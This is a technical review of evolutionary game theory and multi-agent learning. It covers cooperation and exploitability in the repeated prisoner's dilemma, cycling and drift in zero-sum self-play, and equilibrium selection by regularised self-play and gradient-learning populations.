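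The main example is a donation game, in which a player can pay a cost $C$ to give its partner a benefit $B$. A strategy that cooperates with itself is robust if

$$p_{cc}=1,\qquad p_{dc}<\frac{B}{C}(1-p_{cd}),\qquad p_{dd}<\left(\frac{B}{C}-1\right)(1-p_{cd}).$$

The factor $1-p_{cd}$ is the probability of retaliating after being exploited. TFT always retaliates and passes the test. ALLC never retaliates, so both right-hand sides are zero and it fails.

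With fixed payoffs of $B = 3$ and $C = 1$, cooperative strategies quickly became common, in line with earlier work that found robust cooperators dominant. Stewart and Plotkin then let the payoffs evolve too. Mutations changed an individual's benefit and cost together along the line $B = 1.25C + 1.75$. Among cooperators, an individual whose benefit rises by 0.1 while its cost rises by 0.08 earns more, so selection favours larger benefits and costs. The ratio $B/C$ falls in the process. Calculating from their formulas, the share of each type that is robust changes as follows:

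| Benefit | Cost | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Robust share of self-cooperators | Robust share of self-defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 46% | 21% |
| 10.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 21% | 30% |

Defection replaced cooperation, even though mutual cooperation would have yielded a higher payoff than before. The average payoff often fell too. This can happen without drift: win-stay-lose-shift, for instance, is robust when the benefit is three times the cost but not when it is twice the cost or less, so a fall in that ratio can make it exploitable even if the strategy itself doesn't change.

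The result holds under weak selection, with small changes in strategy, and when payoff mutations are rarer than strategy mutations, but it depends on how benefits and costs are linked. If the benefit can grow while the cost stays the same, cooperation remains stable. If costs rise faster than benefits, cooperation becomes more common even though its payoff is lower. In a version where exploited cooperators could evolve to recover part of their loss, the population ended up in a different game, and alternating strategies dominated.

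### Where the results differ

The studies measure different things, which explains part of the apparent conflict. Robust strategies are Nash equilibria, and García and van Veelen also find that large populations are at Nash equilibria nearly all the time. Stewart and Plotkin plot the proportion of 100,000 simulated populations that are near each type. That proportion can stay constant while individual populations keep switching, just as the three-strategy population above spends 72% of its time at TFT but always leaves it.

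Any self-cooperator can still drift into a robust cooperative population, including the 29% of them that aren't robust when $B/C$ is 3. Stewart and Plotkin show that a robust memory-one strategy resists direct invasion by opponents with any length of memory. But a mutant with a longer memory can still tie with the residents and then allow another mutant to invade, so their result doesn't contradict the theorem on indirect invasion.

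The frequency of exact ties depends heavily on how strategies mutate. A memory-one strategy ties exactly with robust cooperators only if $p_{cc}$ equals 1, which practically never happens when the value is drawn at random from a continuous range. About one draw in a hundred comes within 0.01 of 1. A strategy with $p_{cc}$ slightly below 1 occasionally defects against its own kind, which allows selection to act on differences in retaliation. Mutations to TFT's automaton, by contrast, usually produce exact ties.

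García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested the effect of mutation directly by varying how strategies mutate while keeping the game and the selection rule fixed. They used the eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. In one version, every strategy could mutate into every other with equal probability. In the other, a three-digit binary code specified each strategy's first move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection, and a mutation changed one digit.

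With uniform mutation, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths. When each mutation changed only one digit of a strategy's code, that range shrank sharply, and ALLD overtook TFT at much weaker selection. TFT differs from ALLD in two digits, so it could no longer arise directly in a population of defectors. Swapping the codes of two strategies changed which strategy was most common under strong selection to a third one, which defects once and then always cooperates. The long-run level of cooperation in a simulation therefore depends partly on how the programmer represents strategies.

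### Random edits and trained policies

García and van Veelen argue that cleverer strategies can't escape these cycles, because their theorem covers every deterministic strategy. They disagree with researchers who treat the collapse of cooperation as a failure of learning that a better algorithm could fix. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, found that players restricted to a smaller set of strategies can even dominate players who choose from a larger one.

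The existence of a path out carries over to trained policies more readily than the speed at which a population follows it. Mutation changes an automaton without regard to payoff, and selection acts only afterwards, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its policy in response to reward. How often neutral variants appear during training therefore depends on noise in the updates and on the form of the policy, so a rate estimated from random changes to automata can't be used for trained policies.

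Learning could make the first, neutral step out of an equilibrium slower or faster, but it should usually shorten the time between that step and the exploitation that follows, possibly by a lot. In a simulated population of ALLC, defection appears only after a suitable mutation. A learner that tries defecting even occasionally gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3, which gives it a reason to defect again.

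Learning may also reach different strategies than these simulations do. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* contrasts models in which mutants can have any strategy with models in which mutants differ only infinitesimally from the residents and selection follows a gradient. Gradient learners resemble the second kind, so they may be unable to reach a strategy if every small step towards it lowers the payoff, even when a single random mutation could produce it.

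The two algorithms are easier to apply to other systems than the numerical results are. Developers could save successive policies, play each against its predecessors, and record whether it tied or won before it spread. They could also train an opponent against each saved policy to estimate how exploitable that policy is. Value iteration can approximate the best reply to an automaton to any desired accuracy. A neural network has no short list of states, so a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on its exploitability.

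## Exact measurements in zero-sum self-play

Drift among tied strategies matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because some are easier to exploit than others. This is not true of equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, so a learner can move anywhere among them without becoming exploitable. These games are therefore the strongest case for harmless drift. Many learners nonetheless leave the equilibrium set, which researchers can check in small games by calculating the equilibria and best replies exactly.

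### Why all equilibria have the same value

Let $u(p,q)$ be player 1's payoff when player 1 uses strategy $p$ and player 2 uses $q$, so that player 2 earns $-u(p,q)$. If $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both Nash equilibria, then

$$u(p,q) \ge u(p',q) \ge u(p',q') \ge u(p,q') \ge u(p,q).$$

The first and third inequalities hold because player 1 cannot gain by switching strategy. The other two hold because player 2, who gains only by lowering $u$, cannot gain by switching either. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs equal a single value $V$.

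At $(p,q)$, player 2 cannot reduce player 1's payoff below $V$ by changing strategy, so $p$ guarantees player 1 at least $V$. So does $p'$, and so does any mixture of the two, because a mixture's payoff is the weighted average of their payoffs. Similarly, each of player 2's equilibrium strategies holds player 1 to at most $V$. Any equilibrium strategy for player 1 therefore forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for player 2, and every such pair has zero exploitability.

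Outside zero-sum games the second and fourth inequalities fail, because knowing that player 2 can't gain by switching no longer tells us anything about player 1's payoff. If two drivers only need to choose the same side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are equilibria, but a driver following one will collide with a driver following the other. The proof also needs exactly two players, because any two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma, can be made zero-sum by adding a third player whose payoff cancels the sum of the other two. This doesn't change the original players' incentives.

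The result covers only strategies in the equilibrium set, and a strategy can earn the same payoff as an equilibrium strategy without being in that set. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, always playing rock earns the same as the equal mixture. A learner at the equilibrium therefore does not lower its payoff by moving towards rock, even though pure rock is maximally exploitable.

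### How circles become spirals

Under the replicator equation, a rock-paper-scissors population circles the equal mixture because the product of the three shares stays constant. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock earns $s-p$, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-r$. The average payoff across the population is zero, so the logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff. The three rates add up to zero, so $rps$ never changes. Near the centre, one cycle takes about 11 units of time.

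Payoffs do not favour inner orbits over outer ones, but exploitability differs between them. It is close to zero near the centre and approaches 1 near the corners, where almost everyone plays the same strategy. By the Lyapunov theorem, one small push moves the population only to a nearby orbit, but several features of real learning keep pushing it outwards on average.

Finite learning steps can move play away from equilibrium even without randomness, just as a straight step along the tangent to a circle ends outside the circle. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a version of this for multiplicative weights, the exponential rule described earlier. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, the relative entropy between that equilibrium and current play never falls. Play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary,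 where some actions have almost no probability. They also extended the argument to related learning rules, decreasing step sizes and networks of players.

In rock-paper-scissors, a short calculation shows that each step of size $\alpha$ near the centre raises the relative entropy by a fraction $\alpha^2/3$. The relative entropy therefore doubles every 208 steps (about two laps) with $\alpha = 0.1$, and every 20,800 steps (19 laps) with $\alpha = 0.01$. The population still moves outwards without limit if the steps shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$, because their squares have an infinite sum, but not if they shrink as $1/t$.

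Sampling also pushes policies outward. Bauer, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* that Cross learning, which responds to one sampled action at a time, quickly departs from the replicator equation in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose two Cross learners both start at the equal mixture, with payoffs rescaled to 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Each agent's policy has zero expected change, but its relative entropy rises by an average of $5\alpha^2/12$ per round. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the relative entropy reaches about 0.04 after a thousand rounds, the same as for a mixture of 48%, 26% and 26%. An opponent could then win about 0.2 per round on the original payoff scale.

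Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, study noisy learning in continuous time. In their model, each action has a score that accumulates its payoffs plus random shocks, and the player favours actions with high scores. The noise-free replicator equation is a special case. They prove that in any game, at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. Play can settle only on an equilibrium in pure strategies, so it never settles in rock-paper-scissors, which has no such equilibrium.

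In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, Cauvin and colleagues show that the expected time to leave any region away from the boundary is finite, while the expected time to return is infinite. This happens because relative entropy is a convex function of the scores, so shocks equally likely in opposite directions raise its average. Individual runs can still return, and the proof does not show that every run converges to the boundary. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) reports a stronger effect, in which play diverges to the boundary and spends most of its time very close to pure strategies. How far noise pushes play towards the boundary therefore depends partly on how the noise enters the model.

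### Losing a strategy in a finite population

Finite populations drift outwards too, and here the size of the push has an exact derivation. Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, studied a population in which the winner of each encounter replaces the loser with a copy of itself. Let $R$, $P$ and $S$ be the numbers playing rock, paper and scissors. When a rock player replaces a scissors player, the product of the three numbers changes by

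$$(R+1)(S-1)P - RSP = P(S-R) - P.$$

Such replacements happen at a rate proportional to $RS$. If we add the changes in the product from all three kinds of replacement, weighted by their rates, terms like $P(S-R)$ cancel and terms like $-P$ remain. The average product therefore decays at the rate $3/N$ in a population of $N$, which matches Dobrinevski and Frey's result. With a thousand players, it halves about every 21 laps.

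When the product reaches zero, a strategy has died out. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated three copying rules and measured how long this takes. In the zero-sum game, the first strategy disappeared after an average of about $0.54N^2$ single updates under all three rules. For a thousand players, that is 540,000 updates, or 540 per player. A second strategy soon dies out too, because one of the remaining two beats the other and no third strategy is left to beat the winner.

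The average time to lose a strategy did not depend on the strength of selection. It was close to $0.58N^2$, the standard diffusion result for three strategies that always earn the same payoff. Payoff differences move the population around its orbit, but losing a strategy takes about as long as it would by neutral drift alone.

The extinction time is sensitive to the balance between wins and losses. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, payoff differences push the population towards the interior equilibrium, and Schütt and Claussen found that the extinction time then grows exponentially with population size. If a win adds less, extinction comes sooner than in the zero-sum game.

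### Balanced populations with exploitable members

A population with equal numbers of pure rock, paper and scissors players has an exploitability of zero, because a newcomer who meets a random member has an expected payoff of zero whatever it plays. Each member alone has an exploitability of 1. If every player instead randomises equally among the three moves, a newcomer faces the same mix, but each member is also unexploitable on its own.

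If all four kinds of player are present, the share of randomisers can drift while the pure strategies stay in balance. This drift doesn't change the payoffs or the exploitability of the population as a whole, but it matters if a developer trains the population and then deploys one randomly chosen member, because the chance that this member is unexploitable equals the randomisers' share. Choosing a new member for each match does not fully solve the problem, because an opponent who recognises a pure player's strategy after one round of a ten-round match can win the other nine.

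A single learner has the same problem over time. Bauer and colleagues note that in zero-sum games, the average of a replicator path converges to an equilibrium even though the path keeps circling. The latest policy is only one point on that path and may be nearly pure, so many game-solving algorithms output the average of all their policies. Averaging is harder with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

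### How regularised self-play stops the cycling

The alternative is to change the learning rule so that the latest policy converges. Bauer and colleagues do this by adding a constant pull towards a fixed mixture $c$ to Cross learning. In the limit of small steps, their rule follows

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,[(Ax)_i - x \cdot Ax] + M(c_i - x_i),$$

where $M$ is the strength of the pull. In rock-paper-scissors the circles become inward spirals. If $c$ is not the equilibrium, the population settles slightly off target. A calculation near the centre shows the trade-off. With $M = 0.1$, the resting point is about 17% as far from the equilibrium as $c$ is, and deviations halve every 7 units of time. With $M = 0.01$, the error falls to about 2%, but deviations take 69 units to halve.

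In a nine-action version of rock-paper-scissors, this simple rule reliably approached the equilibrium, while three more complicated ones did not at the settings Bauer and colleagues tried. All four rules failed in a three-player version of matching pennies.

Regularised self-play, which penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, removes the remaining error by changing the target of learning. The best-known example is regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the learning rule of the Stratego program DeepNash. In outline, it works as follows.

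1. Choose a reference policy $\rho$, usually one that gives every action the same probability.
2. Estimate the value $v(a)$ of each action $a$ against the current opponent, and update the policy $\sigma$ by
$$\ln \sigma_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{\ln \sigma(a) + \alpha\,v(a) + \alpha\tau \ln \rho(a)}{1+\alpha\tau} + \text{constant},$$
where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.
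3. Repeat step 2 until the policy has roughly settled.
4. Make the current policy the new reference and return to step 2.

Relative entropy shows why this converges. Let $D(x,y)$ be the relative entropy between $x$ and $y$, and suppose for simplicity that the game is symmetric. When the policy settles, the value of each action equals $\tau \ln(\sigma(a)/\rho(a))$ plus a constant. Multiplying by the difference between an equilibrium strategy $x$ and $\sigma$, then summing over actions, gives

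$$D(x,\sigma) = D(x,\rho) - D(\sigma,\rho) - \frac{u(x,\sigma) - u(\sigma,\sigma)}{\tau}.$$

In a symmetric zero-sum game, $u(\sigma,\sigma)$ is zero and an equilibrium strategy never earns less than zero, so the last term cannot increase the distance. Each change of reference brings the policy closer to every equilibrium, and the policy stops moving only when it equals the reference. In rock-paper-scissors with $\tau = 0.5$, each change removes about a third of the remaining distance from the centre. In games with two different roles, the same argument applies to the sum of the players' distances.

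The equation also shows which equilibrium the algorithm reaches if there are several. Suppose all equilibrium strategies earn the same against $\sigma$. Each change of reference then reduces the distance to all of them by the same amount, so the equilibrium closest to the first reference remains the closest, and the policy converges to it. If the first reference is uniform, this is the equilibrium with the highest entropy.

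### Different algorithms, different equilibria

In the June preprint *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) tested this selection on games with known sets of equilibria, comparing R-NaD with several older methods. For each action, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the policy did. It plays actions in proportion to their positive totals and outputs the average of its policies. CFR+ is a faster variant that resets negative totals to zero and gives later policies more weight. Fictitious play repeatedly finds a best reply to the opponent's past play and also outputs an average.

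The table shows the probability of one action in the equilibrium that each method approached. Two of the games have a safe action, which always yields the value of the game. The third is Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the first player can bluff by betting with a jack, the lowest card.

| Game and action | Highest-entropy equilibrium | R-NaD | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
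| Symmetric game, safe action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Asymmetric game, first risky action | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker, bluff with a jack | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.203 |

In the asymmetric game, equilibrium play uses the second risky action twice as often as the first and puts any remaining probability on the safe action. R-NaD plays the safe action 35% of the time, CFR+ about 18%, and fictitious play almost never.

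Leal then generated 180 random games, each with two risky actions and one to three safe ones. Both R-NaD and CFR+ converged in 162 of these games. R-NaD reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94% of them. R-NaD's step size had to match each game's range of payoffs, because with one fixed step size it kept cycling in about half of the games.

CFR+ also moves within an equilibrium set. In the asymmetric game, lengthening the run from 2,000 to 200,000 iterations moved the probability of the first risky action from 0.272 to 0.283, further from the highest-entropy equilibrium, while exploitability continued to fall. This movement is systematic rather than random, since the algorithm uses exact values and gives the same result every time. Its cause is unknown. A common explanation is CFR's rule of ignoring negative totals, but the policy moved even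 further when Leal replaced that rule with a smooth one.

The 180 random games fit the equation for regularised self-play especially well. In each of them, every equilibrium strategy for the player with the safe actions earns exactly the value of the game against any opponent. Under this condition, the policy should converge to the equilibrium nearest the first reference, at least if each reference stays in place until the policy settles. The perfect score therefore confirms that the algorithm behaves as expected in a favourable class of games, but it is weaker evidence about games in which equilibrium strategies earn different amounts against a weak opponent. For the general case, Leal offers the selection rule as a conjecture.

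### When the choice of equilibrium matters

Every equilibrium strategy earns the same against an opponent who replies optimally, so the choice between equilibrium strategies can matter only against opponents who make mistakes. In Kuhn poker, Leal tested the first player's R-NaD and CFR+ strategies against opponents who folded or called too often. The R-NaD strategy did at least as well in all 25 cases, but its advantage never exceeded 0.02 per hand. For comparison, the value of the game to the first player is −1/18 (about −0.056).

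Leal describes the highest-entropy strategy as the better hedge, but the rules of the game suggest a different reason for its advantage. In equilibrium, a first player who bluffs with a jack with probability $c$ bets with a king with probability $3c$. The first player gains $cw/2$ per hand if the opponent mistakenly folds a king to a bet with probability $w$, and the same amount if the opponent mistakenly calls with a jack with probability $w$. Mistakes with a queen make no difference, because their effects on bets with a jack and with a king cancel. The R-NaD strategy does better because it bets more often, which gives the opponent more chances to make these mistakes. An equilibrium with $c = 1/3$ would gain even more, despite its lower entropy.

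Results in Leal's second preprint support the same conclusion. Against an opponent who folds too often, the payoff rises or falls steadily along the set of equilibria, and the highest-entropy equilibrium has no special advantage.

In the asymmetric game and one other matrix game, Leal found differences of 0.003 to 0.008 between the two solvers' strategies, and neither strategy was better against every opponent. If these games have the same structure as the random ones, as their description suggests, exact equilibrium strategies could not differ. The differences would then come from small errors that remained when the solvers stopped.

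### Steering with the reference policy

If the first reference determines the outcome, a developer should be able to choose an equilibrium by choosing the reference. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this in September on five small games. Leal set the reference to a chosen equilibrium, ran the algorithm with the usual changes of reference, and measured where the policy ended up. The average error was 0.007 in the probability that identifies the equilibrium, at a median exploitability of 0.00005. (Leal adds the two players' possible gains together.)

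The reference, rather than the policy's starting point, determined the final bluffing probability in Kuhn poker. A policy that started at 0.05 with a reference at 0.30 ended at 0.30. When Leal swapped the two values, the policy ended at 0.05. Even with a new reference every ten iterations, policies anchored at 0.03 and 0.30 finished close to those values, at about 0.07 and 0.32.

Some failures did not show up in the exploitability figures. In the symmetric game with a safe action, the default step size produced policies with a median exploitability of only 0.0007, which by the usual test meant they had nearly converged. But the probability of the safe action varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.10. In an earlier version of the study, a single run had landed near the expected equilibrium by luck. A step size one quarter as large, with more iterations and a few other adjustments,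 removed nearly all of the variation. We would expect such variation on a flat set, where payoffs do not indicate a policy's position, so only repeated runs can reveal it.

Another failure in the asymmetric game did not show up in exploitability. When Leal asked for a probability of 0.32 for the first risky action, close to the maximum of one third, the policy ended near 0.19 even with the smaller step size. Its exploitability was below 0.00000001, so it had found a different equilibrium from the one requested.

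If the reference stays fixed outside the equilibrium set, the policy settles where the penalty balances differences in payoff, and an opponent can exploit those differences. In Kuhn poker, the resulting exploitability was 0.08 to 0.25, more than the absolute value of the game. Weakening the penalty helped only up to a point, after which the policy became unstable again.

Both preprints have the same single author, and the second builds on the first, so they don't confirm each other independently. Their games are also tiny, and those in the second have between 2 and 12 distinct decision situations. Because the games are so small, every reported equilibrium can be checked exactly, which is impossible in a game like Stratego. Leal also trained small neural networks on Kuhn poker. A simple network followed the reference about as closely as a lookup table did, while a network with an attention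 layer varied more between runs.

None of these experiments estimated action values from sampled games, as large-scale training must. Fan and Farina (2026) show in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that sampling can add persistent noise to these estimates. A standard training method judges an action partly by what happens later in the same game, which depends on the moves the players happen to sample. For a single agent, this noise tends to fade as the policy becomes more predictable. In matching pennies, the equilibrium requires players to keep randomising, so the noise persists even if the learner estimates the value of each position exactly. Fan and Farina's method averages over possible later moves and lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives in medium-sized games.

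Noise of this kind could also undo steering. If it moves the policy along a set of equilibria, no payoff difference moves it back, and the next change of reference makes the new position the target, so errors could accumulate from one reference to the next. A permanently fixed reference would prevent this, but it can do so without making the policy more exploitable only if the developer already knows an equilibrium to use.

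## Simulated populations that learn by gradient ascent

A gradient learner calculates how quickly its payoff would rise as each parameter of its policy increases, then changes each parameter in proportion. When strategies tie exactly, changing the parameters doesn't change the payoff, so the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same. In a population that learns by copying, by contrast, chance keeps changing the shares of tied strategies such as tit-for-tat (TFT) and unconditional cooperation (ALLC).

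Gradient learners can still leave a tie if their gradient estimates are noisy, if a large step carries them past the point where payoffs are equal, or if another agent changes its strategy and so breaks the tie for everyone who meets it. Only noise produces neutral drift, because in the other two cases payoff differences cause the change.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* points out that copying assumes agents measure success in the same way and can observe each other's strategies and results. A gradient learner, by contrast, needs to know only how small changes in its own strategy affect its payoff.

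### A partner who makes every strategy equal

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied such learners in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by a larger amount $b$. A strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated (reciprocity, $p$) and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected (forgiveness, $q$). TFT has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, ALLC has $p = q = 1$, and unconditional defection (ALLD) has $p = q = 0$. The difference $r = p - q$ measures how strongly a player responds to its partner's last move.

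Let $x_1$ be the fraction of rounds in which the learner cooperates, and $x_2$ the same fraction for its partner. The learner earns $bx_2 - cx_1$ per round. Its partner cooperates with probability $q_2$ after a defection and $q_2 + r_2$ after a cooperation, so $x_2 = q_2 + r_2x_1$. Substituting this into the payoff gives

$$\text{payoff} = b\,q_2 + (b\,r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

The learner controls only $x_1$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, its payoff against a partner with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ is $0.1 + 0.3x_1$, so it does better by cooperating. If the partner's $q$ is $0.7$ instead, the payoff is $0.7 - 0.3x_1$, and the learner does better by defecting. If $r_2$ equals $c/b$, $x_1$ drops out of the payoff and every strategy earns $bq_2$.

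Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) has this property. It always reciprocates cooperation and forgives a defection with probability $1 - c/b$, which is one half here. Every other strategy on the line $p - q = 0.5$ has the property too, as do the equalisers in Stewart and Plotkin's study. If all agents are on this line, every gradient is zero, so the line is a neutral set. Cooperation along it ranges from almost none at one end to almost full at GTFT.

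GTFT is still not neutrally stable. ALLD earns 0.5 per round against GTFT, the same as GTFT earns against itself. But defectors do better against each other, earning 0, than GTFT does against them, since it forgives every second defection and so loses 0.25 per round. Selection therefore favours defectors from the start. The mix of TFT and ALLC at exactly 5/9 failed the test for the same reason.

### Equal and varied learning rates

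Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation had 2,500 agents with random initial strategies, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. At each step, every agent computed the exact gradient of its average payoff against the whole population and moved its strategy in that direction, so nothing was random after the start. Both probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of mistakes. Every agent had a learning rate of 0.2 in one version and its own fixed rate between 0.01 and 0.39 in the other.

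Both populations began in the same way. The one with equal rates ended at ALLD, with payoffs near zero, while the one with varied rates approached GTFT, with payoffs near the maximum of 0.5.

Forgiveness collapsed first. The initial values of $p$ and $q$ were equally high on average, so the typical partner had an $r$ of about zero, and cooperating with it did not increase an agent's payoff. All agents therefore started to lose both reciprocity and forgiveness. Fast learners soon reached the minimum forgiveness, and by then they had lost much of their reciprocity too.

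The slow learners have hardly moved, and the population now consists largely of defectors. Partners who rarely cooperate give an agent few chances to reciprocate, so its value of $p$ has little effect on its payoff. Against a population of pure defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity, so a slow learner that started with high reciprocity loses its forgiveness but keeps its reciprocity. Payoffs barely act on reciprocity here, just as they barely act on untested responses in the ultimatum minigame. Reciprocity would drift in a copying population, but exact gradients leave it almost unchanged.

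In the second stage, all agents have minimum forgiveness and differ only in reciprocity. Whether a defector gains from becoming more reciprocal depends on its partners. Each partner contributes to the gradient in proportion to $(br - c)(1 + r)$. This expression is about 1 for a TFT partner and −0.5 for an ALLD partner, so if only these two strategies are present, defectors start to move towards reciprocity once TFT players make up more than a third of the population. Agents already close to TFT need far fewer TFT partners, because a small rise in reciprocity makes their runs of mutual cooperation much longer. A TFT partner affects another TFT player's gradient about 60,000 times as strongly as it affects a defector's.

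This explains why the highest values of reciprocity matter more than the average. The population with equal rates reached this stage with higher average reciprocity, but its most reciprocal agents were further from TFT. When Wolfe and Plotkin swapped equal and varied learning rates at this point, populations that had arrived with varied rates still went on to GTFT, provided the new equal rates were low enough, and those that had arrived with equal rates still ended at ALLD. Varied rates therefore have their effect during the collapse, when they preserve high reciprocity.

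Wolfe and Plotkin prove sufficient conditions for a population at minimum forgiveness to reach ALLD or TFT, but the proof for TFT assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum. In the simulation with varied rates, agents became more forgiving before the population met the condition for TFT. The proof supports the proposed mechanism but does not cover the path the population took.

In the third stage, the population moves towards GTFT. Agents near TFT become more forgiving first, and the defectors follow, with the fast learners ahead of the slow ones. By step 5,800 every agent had the maximum reciprocity of 0.999, and average forgiveness was 0.41.

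In the last stage, forgiveness rises slowly towards 0.499. Without mistakes, all levels of forgiveness would do equally well in this stage, since fully reciprocal players would never defect and their forgiveness would have no effect. With a mistake rate of 0.001, forgiving more has a slight advantage. If all agents had a forgiveness of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.2, each step would raise forgiveness by only about 0.00008.

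Once average forgiveness passes one half, defecting becomes worthwhile, so the small advantage from mistakes takes the population to the edge of the safe part of the tie. In the simulation, a few very forgiving agents then lowered their reciprocity to exploit the others. The others became less forgiving, which reduced the gain from exploitation. After 25,000 steps, only one agent was still below maximum reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a sample of 125 agents, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran ten billion more updates. The sample came close to GTFT but did not reach it.

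Selection drives all four stages, and no neutral drift occurs. In runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, cooperation was more common when the game's ratio of benefit to cost was higher, and more varied learning rates let it survive at somewhat lower ratios. At some ratios, cooperation did not survive however much the learning rates varied. Outcomes differed between runs with 10 agents but were nearly the same in every run with 1,000.

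### Leaving the equilibrium and coming back

Wolfe and Plotkin report that cooperation can recover from a disturbance when learning rates vary, and that disturbing a single agent can destabilise a population at GTFT. These findings describe different parts of the same process.

If one agent's $r$ falls below $c/b$, all the others gain slightly by cooperating less with it. As they do so, their own values of $r$ also fall below $c/b$, which gives everyone a further reason to cooperate less. Varied learning rates do not prevent this decline, but they do affect whether the population later returns to cooperation.

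| Learning rates | Disturbance to a population at GTFT | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All agents move to one strategy with $r$ below $c/b$ | Never returns | Proof, for learning rates that are not too large |
| Equal | A random fraction of 250 agents, each displaced by up to 0.01 in a random direction | No agent regained maximum reciprocity | 500 simulations |
| Varied | All 250 agents become more forgiving by 0.000001 | Leaves GTFT, then recovers | Simulation |
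| Varied | Same random displacements as above | All agents regained maximum reciprocity | 500 simulations |

The equations behind the proof show how a population with equal rates leaves GTFT. Agents that all share one strategy receive identical updates. With the simulation's values, the gap between $r$ and $c/b$ at first grows by about 27% per step, so a gap of $10^{-6}$ reaches 0.1 after roughly fifty steps. If the steps are small, the population moves along a quarter-circle centred on TFT, from a reciprocity of 1 and a forgiveness of 0.5 to a reciprocity of 0.5 and a forgiveness of 0. By the end of the arc, cooperation has almost disappeared. Reciprocity then declines slowly until the population reaches ALLD.

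When learning rates vary across agents, the agents separate as soon as they start to move. Slow learners keep their high reciprocity while the others lose theirs, and the slow learners later bring the population back, much as in the main simulation. The recovery is slow at first, followed by oscillations that die out.

GTFT is therefore not Lyapunov stable, because tiny disturbances can grow. Populations with varied rates still return to it in simulations, but a developer who checked only the final state would miss the period when they were away from it.

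The random displacements test recovery only partly, because Wolfe and Plotkin counted a population as recovered once every agent had regained maximum reciprocity, which can happen well before forgiveness settles at its GTFT value. Their proof for equal rates does not cover agents displaced in different directions, so the result for those agents rests on simulation.

### Adding noise

Wolfe and Plotkin also gave agents with equal learning rates a small random change at every step. These populations reached strategies close to GTFT, so populations can avoid defection even without varied learning rates.

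Neutral drift probably contributes here. When nearly everyone defects, the gradient lowers an agent's reciprocity by only 0.0001 per step, while noise typically moves it by 0.01, even at the lower of the two levels. Reciprocity can therefore drift upwards despite the gradient until enough agents are near TFT for selection to take over. This would be indirect invasion in reverse, because drift in an almost unused response would allow the population to leave defection. Wolfe and Plotkin did not test this explanation, for example by adding noise to reciprocity alone.

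Noise did not help isolated pairs cooperate. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy gradient learners, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. But the random changes in these runs were at least ten times smaller than in the population runs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of population size from that of the amount of noise.

Other kinds of learner respond differently. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied pairs of learners that estimated the value of each action, remembered the previous round and occasionally tried an action at random. Wolfe and Plotkin cite the paper for its finding that random fluctuations in learning raised cooperation. Mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, so the noise moved learners between outcomes with different payoffs rather than causing neutral drift among strategies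 with equal payoffs.

### Learning from one random partner at a time

In an earlier paper, *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found that selfish learners can learn to cooperate when they play within a population. They simulated 1,000 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After each game, both partners took a small step up the gradient of their own payoff. In fixed pairs, most learners fell into defection and the average payoff ended just above 1. When agents met a new random partner for every game, the average first fell and then rose to 3.

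McAvoy and colleagues contrast gradient ascent with copying. A gradient learner never adopts its partner's strategy, and its update may even make the two less alike. The gradient can also differ between strategies that look the same in play. Two ALLC players learn to defect because each can gain by exploiting the other, whereas two TFT players continue to cooperate.

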